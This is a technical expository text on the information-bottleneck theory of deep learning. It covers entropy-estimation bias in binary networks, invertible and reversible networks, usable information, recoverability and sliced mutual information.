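The coarsest quantisation leaves two values per activation. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020) plotted information planes for networks in which every weight and every hidden activation is −1 or +1. During training, the gradients adjust a real-valued counterpart of each weight, and the network uses only its sign. They still sorted activations into 30 bins, but this had no effect on the hidden layers because their activations occupied only two of the bins.

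On the 2017 task, with hidden layers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, the information about the input started low and no separate compression phase followed. The layers hardly moved in the information plane for the first few epochs, which Raj and colleagues attribute to the time the real-valued weights take to change sign. On MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 units, the layers compressed from the start while they were fitting the labels. Random variation didn't come to dominate the gradients in either case. The average and variation of the gradients stayed on the same scale on the 2017 task and shrank together on MNIST. This is further evidence that compression doesn't need a phase of random weight changes.

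Thanh Tang Nguyen and Jaesik Choi, whose work Geiger reviews, studied binary units that switch on at random, with a probability set by their weighted sum. They could calculate the mutual information exactly on the 2017 task. Both I(X;T) and I(T;Y) rose throughout training, and no compression phase appeared even when the training objective rewarded a low I(X;T).

Finite mutual information can still be hard to measure. Raj and colleagues had 60,000 training images, but a layer of 20 binary units has 1,048,576 possible states. Quantisation doesn't solve this shortage of samples.

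### The plug-in estimate and its limits

The usual way to estimate the entropy of a discrete layer is to run N inputs through the network, count how often each state t occurs, and treat the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. If state t occurs n_t times, the estimate is

Ĥ(T) = Σ (n_t/N) log₂ (N/n_t).

Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. It is too low on average, because chance makes the frequencies more uneven than the probabilities. If we toss a fair coin twice, the tosses match half the time, giving an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, giving 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

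With plenty of samples, the entropy estimate falls short on average by about (S − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where S is the number of states that can occur and N is the number of samples. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, describes a common correction that adds this amount back, using the number of observed states for S. But when samples are scarce relative to states, many states are never observed, and Paninski warns that even corrected estimates are then likely to be biased. The usual error bars drastically understate the error.

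The table shows the approximate shortfall for a layer of binary units whose states are all equally likely.

| Binary units | States | Samples | Shortfall in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 800 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 256 | 800 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,000 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 60,000 | at least 4.1 |

The last row doesn't need the formula, because an estimate from N samples can never exceed log₂ N bits. For 60,000 samples that limit is 15.9 bits, but the true entropy is 20 bits. An estimate at the limit doesn't reflect changes in the true entropy above it.

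The rule of thumb of Nothnagel and Geiger, which allows about 1,024 states for 10,000 samples, limits them to ten binary units on MNIST. On the 2017 task, with a validation set of about 800 patterns, the limit is about seven. The rule comes from a result that Wu and Yang (2014) proved in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*. For k states, it requires N to be at least of the order of

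k² / (log k)².

With base-2 logarithms, this comes to 334 samples for seven units, 1,024 for eight and 10,486 for ten. These figures are rough because the result does not specify a constant factor.

The rule is also stricter than an accurate plug-in estimate requires. Wu and Yang's threshold marks the point above which the plug-in estimate does about as well as the best possible estimator, up to a constant factor. Below it a better estimator exists, but the plug-in estimate can still be good. Its worst-case error becomes small once N is well above k, and it fails when N is no larger than k. An experimenter who can tolerate an error of a quarter of a bit could analyse eight units with 800 samples, but 60,000 samples are too few for twenty units, which have far more states than that.

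The plug-in estimate usually underestimates the information by more when a layer uses many states than when it uses few. If training reduces the number of states in use, the estimate therefore tends to understate the drop in information. So the compression that Raj and colleagues found on MNIST is probably real, but its size and starting time are uncertain, because the true information could have dropped by several bits before the estimate fell below its ceiling.

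### Does the criticism reach the 8-bit study?

Nothnagel and Geiger make the same criticism of Lorenzen and colleagues. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activations has 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹, states, and their rule would require about 10³⁵ samples for a reliable estimate. They acknowledge that a layer carrying little information would occupy far fewer states, but nobody knows beforehand how much information a layer carries. They take values close to log N as a sign that the estimate has reached its maximum possible value.

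The criticism is sound for MNIST. The images are a sample of all the digits that people might write, and a value near log₂ 70,000, or 16.1 bits, shows only that almost every image in the dataset has its own state. A layer of ten 8-bit units could carry up to 80 bits about handwritten digits in general, and the amount it carries could change a great deal during training while the measured curve stayed flat. The "constant maximum" in the wider networks therefore doesn't show that those layers preserve all the information in handwritten digits.

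The criticism fails on the 2017 task. The 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs, so counting gives the exact value whether the layer has a hundred possible states or 10¹⁹, and 12 bits is the right answer. The main findings of Lorenzen and colleagues about tanh and ReLU therefore stand. The researchers state that the dataset is the true distribution in the experiments on the 2017 task, and that they do not discuss the uncertainty from finite samples in their other experiments.

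Nothnagel and Geiger could have used the same fact to get exact values for every layer by running all 4,096 patterns through the trained networks. They instead estimated the information from about 800 validation patterns and marked the estimates for layers with eight and ten units on this task as unreliable.

### Compression in 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, on the 2017 task, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The fully connected hidden layers had activations of 0 or 1, but the weights and any convolutional layers kept ordinary precision. Many of the set-ups differed only in the strength of weight decay. They analysed only layers narrow enough for their rule, apart from the two layers just mentioned.

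The compression score was the share of a layer's peak information lost by the end of training, averaged over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs. A layer that peaks at 8 bits and ends at 6 scores 25%. The large majority of experiments scored 25% or more. Stronger weight decay tended to increase the score, more clearly on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. Later layers appeared to compress less than earlier ones.

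The score can't be negative, since no average exceeds the peak, so only its size is informative. It also doesn't depend on when the fall happened. Nothnagel and Geiger call the phenomenon late-stage compression, but in the three networks they show in detail the information was highest at the first epoch, and the falls that followed had little in common:

- In a network with layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units on MNIST, the information in the last hidden layer fell within about a hundred epochs and ended just above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. This suggests that the layer had mostly settled on ten binary patterns, one for each digit. Its accuracy was 96.8%.
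- In a small network on FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer first lost information and then regained it until its value approached that of the layer before. Since each layer is a function of the previous one, equal values would mean that the last layer merges nothing and only relabels the states it receives. Accuracy was 83.0%.
- In a version of LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, the information about the input fell early, faster than the information about the label rose. This network reached only 53.3%.

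None of the three examples shows the short rise and long fall of the 2017 plots. Binary networks do lose information about the input during training, often a lot of it, but these examples don't support a separate second phase.

### Compression and accuracy

To test whether compressed layers go with better performance, Nothnagel and Geiger ranked the networks in each group by their final information about the input and by their accuracy on validation data. The rank correlation between the two orders ranges from −1, when they are opposite, to 1, when they are identical. If compression goes with better performance, the correlation should be negative. The 19 correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Twelve were positive and statistically significant, four were negative and significant, and three were not significant.

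| Dataset | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | Layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 units | 0.55 |
| MNIST | Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | −0.76 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | −0.57 |
| MNIST | Hourglass | 0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5 with other layer widths | 0.49 |

All values in the table are for the last hidden layer. A single dataset can give strong correlations in both directions, as MNIST does.

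Some of the positive correlations arise because a very narrow layer limits both information and accuracy. The bottleneck and hourglass groups include networks whose narrowest layer has 2 to 10 units. Two binary units have four states, so every later layer carries at most 2 bits and the network can predict at most four of the ten classes. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether compression would help a network with enough capacity.

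Weight decay complicates the correlations in the other groups because it affects both information and accuracy. In the MNIST network with the correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay raised the information and lowered the accuracy. In the small FashionMNIST network, both rose at first and dropped once the penalty became too strong, which gave a correlation of 0.77 in the last hidden layer. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can have little information about the input either because it has discarded irrelevant detail or because it has become useless for the task, as in an underfitted network. They cannot yet explain why stronger weight decay increases the information in some architectures.

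## What mutual information leaves out about a layer, and measures that capture it

An image and an encrypted copy of it have the same mutual information with every label, because mutual information depends on which inputs stay distinct, not on how hard they are to tell apart. Researchers have therefore proposed measures of how much information a particular kind of decoder can extract from a layer.

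### Invariance under invertible maps

Let φ be an invertible function and let T′ = φ(T). Since T′ is a function of T, the data processing inequality gives I(X;T′) ≤ I(X;T). But T = φ⁻¹(T′) is also a function of T′, so I(X;T) ≤ I(X;T′), and the two must be equal. The same argument works for X. For any invertible φ and ψ,

I(ψ(X);φ(T)) = I(X;T).

*Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) states this as the equality case of the data processing inequality. It holds for infinite values too.

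Any layer that is an injective function of the input, trained or not, has I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) for every label Y. Nearly all tanh layers are injective on a finite dataset. With ten equally common digits and no ambiguous images, the raw pixels, a random tanh layer and a trained tanh layer all have log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the digit. For continuous inputs, a tanh layer with at least as many units as the input has components is injective for almost all weights. Its information about the input is then infinite, but its information about the label is still I(X;Y), which is finite.

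Moving the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to new positions according to a fixed list makes the image look like static. Anyone with the list can restore the original, so the scrambled image still has 3.3 bits of information about which digit it shows. How much harder the digit is to read depends on the reader. A person can no longer recognise it. A linear classifier can do as well as before once its weights are rearranged to match. A convolutional network would probably do worse, because its filters rely on neighbouring pixels being related.

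Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues give a similar example in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019). A PNG file determines the image exactly, but a linear classifier would probably do worse reading the file's bits than reading the pixels.

They also tested the point on trained networks. They cut MNIST images in half and passed the top and bottom halves through separate encoders. The encoders were designed to be invertible whatever their weights, so the true mutual information between the two encoded halves was constant. When they trained the encoders to increase an estimate of it, the estimate rose, and so did the accuracy of a linear classifier that read the digit from the encoded top half. They then trained an encoder of the same design to make a linear classifier fail. The classifier's accuracy started near 85%, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the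 raw pixels, and fell from there, while the mutual information stayed the same as in the first experiment.

### Networks with equal values and different quality

According to Amjad and Geiger, a layer in a classifier should be informative about the label, contain little else about the input, allow a simple decision rule, and change little when noise disturbs the input. The bottleneck objective has terms for informativeness and compression, but none for simplicity or robustness. To show what the objective omits, they constructed pairs of small ReLU networks for which it has the same value.

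In one example, the inputs come from four separate regions, two for each label. This table shows illustrative outputs for such a pair, assuming the regions are equally likely.

| Region | Label | Output of network A | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both outputs have 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label. A single threshold at 1/2 separates the labels perfectly in network A, but in network B it leaves one region of each label on each side, so the thresholded output has 0 bits of information about the label. Classifying network B's outputs correctly takes three thresholds. If the outputs vary continuously within each region, both networks have infinite information about the input, and mutual information still does not distinguish them.

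Another pair of networks differs in robustness. Suppose that inputs with label 0 lie on the horizontal axis between 0 and 1/2, and inputs with label 1 lie on the vertical axis between 1/2 and 1. (Amjad and Geiger use thin strips instead of lines.) The first network outputs x₁ + x₂ and has its threshold at 1/2. The second outputs x₂ alone and has its threshold at 1/4. Both outputs have infinite information about the input and all the available information about the label. If noise moves the label-1 input (0, 0.52) to (0, 0.47), the sum drops below 1/2 and the first network gets the label wrong. The second still gets it right, because 0.47 is well above 1/4.

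They also describe two networks that give identical outputs for every input that can occur, although one network's output changes abruptly in the gaps between the regions. Noise can push an input into a gap, where the outputs differ. Because the two networks have the same activations on all the data, no measure computed from those activations, including mutual information, can show which network is more robust. Finding out requires disturbing the inputs and observing the effect.

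Measuring the information after applying a fixed decision rule, such as a threshold at 1/2, does distinguish network A from network B. Amjad and Geiger consider this remedy and others, including adding noise, but think it may be better to reward the desired properties directly during training.

### Reversible networks

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a network that loses no information before its final readout and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each block divides its activations into two halves, a and b, and outputs

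(b, a + F(b)),

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To run the block backwards, take b from the first position, compute F(b) again and subtract it from the second. F itself doesn't have to be invertible. For example, with a = 3, b = 5 and F(b) = max(0, b − 1), the block outputs (5, 7), and 7 − F(5) = 3 recovers a.

The earlier RevNets used blocks like this but also contained steps such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced those steps with an invertible rearrangement that moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels. Their network can lose information only at the end, where it averages over positions, applies a ReLU and computes a score for each class.

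| Network | Parameters | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, large | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, small | 29 million | 26.7% |

The large version matches the ResNet but needs about seven times as many parameters, while the small version is 2 percentage points worse. Jacobsen and colleagues think more engineering could narrow the gap. *m-RevNet* (2021) also reports that some reversible networks perform worse than comparable ResNets, but its own reversible design did better than ResNets with the same number of parameters. A network therefore doesn't need to lose information in its hidden layers to classify well, even on a large and varied dataset.

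Running the small i-RevNet backwards from its last invertible layer reproduced the validation images with an average relative error of 0.000003, close to the limit of the computer's precision. Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the activations at each depth, using 100 of the classes. The classifiers' accuracy rose with depth, much as in a ResNet, although the label information I(T;Y) was the same at every depth.

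The network also squeezed its inputs without merging them. For a typical photograph, 1,000 of about 150,000 directions accounted for 80% of the squared size of the network's response to small changes in the input. An experimenter who binned these activations or added noise to them might well have measured compression, even though the network discards no information.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the reader into the definition. Choose a family V of decoders. Given a layer's activations t, a decoder f outputs a probability for each label, and f[t](y) is the probability it gives to label y. The uncertainty that remains for the best decoder in the family is

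H_V(Y|T) = inf E[log₂ (1/f[T](Y))],

where the infimum runs over all f in V. Machine-learning researchers know the quantity inside the infimum as the cross-entropy loss. H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for decoders that receive no activations and so have to give every example the same probabilities. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|T).

Xu and colleagues require that a decoder can always ignore the activations, so the difference is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. If the labels come from a finite set and the decoders in V can output any fixed set of probabilities, usable information lies between 0 and I(T;Y). If the target is real-valued and the decoders are linear and predict with a fixed Gaussian spread, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the target's variance that linear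 regression explains.

The direction of the arrow matters because usable information isn't symmetric. For example, cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If V contains only fast decoders, the input of such a function has far more usable information about the output than the output has about the input.

### An exclusive-or label

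Suppose a layer has two independent units, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. The layer determines the label, so I(T;Y) = 1 bit.

Let V be the family of logistic decoders, which compute a weighted sum of the activations and turn it into a probability with a sigmoid. The best logistic decoder sets both weights to zero and gives each label a probability of 1/2. From there, a small increase in the weight on A helps when (A, B) = (1, 0) and hurts equally when it is (1, 1). The same is true of B, and changing the constant term can't help because the labels are equally common. Since the loss is convex and no small change reduces it, no other logistic decoder does better. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, and the usable information is 0.

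The next layer can add a third unit, C = max(0, A + B − 1), which is 1 only when A and B are both 1. The label then equals A + B − 2C. A logistic decoder can use the sum k(A + B − 2C − 1/2), which is k/2 for label 1 and −k/2 for label 0. At k = 10 it gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, and the remaining uncertainty goes to 0 as k grows.

| Layer | Bits about the input | Bits about the label | Usable bits about the label |
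|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The extra unit gave an unrestricted decoder no new information, since C is a function of A and B. The increase doesn't violate the data processing inequality, which holds for mutual information because any decoder for the later layer can be turned into an equally good one for the earlier layer by first computing the later layer. An unrestricted family always contains this combined decoder, but the logistic family doesn't, because computing C takes a ReLU, which a logistic decoder lacks. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes such processing as making existing information more usable without creating any.

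Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, if the encryption is reversible in principle. For a program that can only analyse ordinary language, the encrypted message has almost no usable information about the topic until someone decrypts it.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, because it doesn't require estimating a distribution in hundreds of dimensions. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, if the family isn't too flexible. The decoder can overfit the samples when the family is very flexible, and it may miss the relationship when the family is very simple.

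### Usable information during training

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) tracked this kind of quantity in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*. They trained a small neural network to decode a variable from each layer, then subtracted the network's test loss from the variable's entropy.

One of Kleinman and colleagues' tasks resembles the exclusive-or example. The input describes a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, on the left and right. The network must choose the side whose target matches the checkerboard's main colour. It needs the colour to work out the side, but not afterwards. They used ReLU networks with the hidden-layer widths of the 2017 experiment, 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3. After training, the last hidden layer had 1 bit of usable information about the side and almost none about the colour. If they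 first trained the network to report the colour, some colour information stayed in the layers.

They also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, to decide whether the class number of a CIFAR-10 photograph was odd or even. Usable information about the exact class, which the task did not require, rose early in training and began to fall at around epoch 100.

Kleinman and colleagues regard this result as consistent with the disputed idea that networks first acquire irrelevant information and later discard it. In one respect it is better evidence for that idea than the 2017 plots, because it concerns a specific irrelevant variable and a network of realistic size. But the decoder was a small network trained on limited data, so the 512 activations of the last layer may still have contained the exact class in a form that this decoder could no longer extract.

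### How much of its own input a layer lets one recover

Spiridonov and colleagues applied a related measure to nine networks trained on ImageNet. They looked at each convolutional layer separately and asked how well one can reconstruct what the layer receives from what it puts out. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch at a time, so they worked with patches:

1. Run 48,000 images through the network and, at every convolutional layer, record one patch of the layer's input per image.
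2. Compute the layer's output for that patch, including normalisation and the activation function.
3. Use 40,000 of the patches to fit a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the output.
4. Compute R² on the remaining 8,000. Spiridonov and colleagues call this value recoverability. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the decoder does no better than the average patch.

Recoverability is measured for each layer from that layer's own input, so a low value at a deep layer doesn't include losses from earlier layers. It still fell with depth among layers whose filters cover more than one position, from about 1.0 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again in the last layer, to 0.79.

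How much a layer compresses its input predicted recoverability more consistently than the layer's depth did. A patch may contain 1,152 numbers but vary mainly in a few hundred directions. Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions needed to explain 98% of the variance and divided by the number of filters, a ratio they call effective compression. Its rank correlation with recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks. Depth predicted recoverability well in networks that repeat one type of layer, such as VGG16 (−0.97), but was not a significant predictor in ResNet50 or MobileNetV2, where wide and narrow layers alternate.

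Four layers of ResNet50 illustrate the difference. Each has patches of 1,152 numbers and 128 filters, a nominal ratio of 9.

| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

To test how much of this is due to training, Spiridonov and colleagues gave each layer random weights, fed it the same patches and fitted a new decoder. Averaged over layers, the input was less recoverable with trained weights than with random ones in eight of the nine ImageNet networks, but mostly by very little. The difference was −0.10 in AlexNet and −0.003 in ResNet50, and they consider effects below about 0.01 too small to separate from the choice of decoder.

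A small average change in recoverability can result from larger changes that cancel. In SqueezeNet, training raised recoverability by 0.17 in the layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.13 in those with larger filters. Spiridonov and colleagues also copied individual properties of the trained weights onto random weights. In ResNet50, copying the directions to which the filters respond raised recoverability by 0.035. Copying the relative strengths of those responses lowered it by 0.021, and copying how often the units are active lowered it by 0.022.

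Two layers can have the same mutual information with the input but very different recoverability. Suppose the input has two independent normal components with variances 100 and 1. One layer passes on only the large component and another only the small one. Each layer rescales its component to variance 1 and adds noise with standard deviation 0.1. Both layers have 3.3 bits of information about the input, but recoverability is 0.98 for the first and 0.01 for the second, because R² weights each component by its variance. The two measures can also rank filters in opposite orders. In a Gaussian model of patches from ResNet18, with noise added, Spiridonov and colleagues found that the trained filters of three layers carried less mutual information than random filters at every noise level. In two of those layers, the trained filters still gave higher recoverability than the random ones when the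 noise was low.

### Sliced mutual information

Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, restrict the view of the data instead of the decoder. Pick a random direction θ in the space of X and a random direction φ in the space of Y. Project both variables onto these directions, which turns each into a single number, and compute the mutual information of the two numbers. Sliced mutual information is the average over all directions:

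SI(X;Y) = E[I(θ·X; φ·Y)].

Like mutual information, sliced mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent. It can be finite where mutual information is infinite, and the number of samples needed to estimate it doesn't grow exponentially with dimension, because each term involves only two numbers. With n samples and m random pairs of directions, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√m.

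Sliced mutual information isn't invariant under invertible maps. In an example by Goldfeld and Greenewald, X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables and Y = X₁. Scaling X₂ by a factor a, with 0 < a ≤ 1, is invertible, and the mutual information between (X₁, aX₂) and Y is infinite for every a. The sliced value, which averages over projection directions, is log₂(1 + 1/a), or 1 bit at a = 1, 2 bits at a = 1/3 and 3 bits at a = 1/7. It grows as a shrinks because the irrelevant component then adds less noise to X₁ in a random projection.

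Semenenko and colleagues show that sliced mutual information can mislead as a measure of how accessible information is. It can rise when components repeat the same information, even if the mutual information falls. For example, let X and Y each have ten independent normal components, with corresponding components correlated at 0.9. The mutual information is 12 bits, or 1.2 bits per component, but the sliced value is below 0.09 bits because two random directions rarely line up. Suppose we then replace every component of X with a copy of its first component, and do the same for Y. The mutual information falls by nine-tenths, but the sliced value rises to 1.2 bits.

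In this model its upper limit also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, even as the correlation approaches 1, and is about 0.001 bits at d = 512. A lower value in a wider layer may therefore be due to the width alone, and Semenenko and colleagues warn against comparing values across dimensions.

### The choices behind each number

Each of these measures avoids a constant or infinite value by adding a decoder family, a set of projections or a noise level, none of which the network specifies. The exclusive-or layer with units A and B has 0 usable bits for logistic decoders. It has 0.31 usable bits for decoders that apply a hard threshold to a weighted sum of the units and can assign any probability to each side, which do best by testing whether at least one unit is on. For an unrestricted decoder it has 1 bit. A figure for usable information therefore means little without the decoder family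 used to compute it.

Researchers who train decoders on hidden layers disagree about which family of decoders to use. Some prefer the simplest, so that success reflects the layer and not the decoder. Others prefer the most powerful, because a weak decoder underestimates the information in the layer. But if the layer is injective, the most powerful decoder just gives I(X;Y), which is the same for trained and random weights. Linear decoders are a natural choice for the last hidden layer because the network's output layer computes weighted sums. Earlier layers feed into many more layers of processing, which no simple family of decoders matches.

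Spiridonov and colleagues tested how much the choice of decoder matters by repeating part of their study with larger, nonlinear decoders. In layers that squeeze their input, the larger decoders kept recovering more, so the published values are lower limits on what a better decoder could achieve. The comparison with random weights was more stable, keeping the same sign in 18 of 20 cases.

Researchers can also justify their choices by checking them against an outcome that matters independently. In *InfoQ*, Akbulut, Shalby and colleagues (2025) used sliced mutual information to decide how many bits each layer of an image classifier needs, noting that the exact information about a continuous input is infinite. They had to choose an encoder to summarise the images, an estimator for the projected values, and the layers at which to measure. To choose those layers, they reduced the precision of one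 layer at a time and kept only the measuring points where the change in sliced information correlated above 0.7 with the loss of accuracy. For this purpose, the measure only has to predict which layers are sensitive to rounding.
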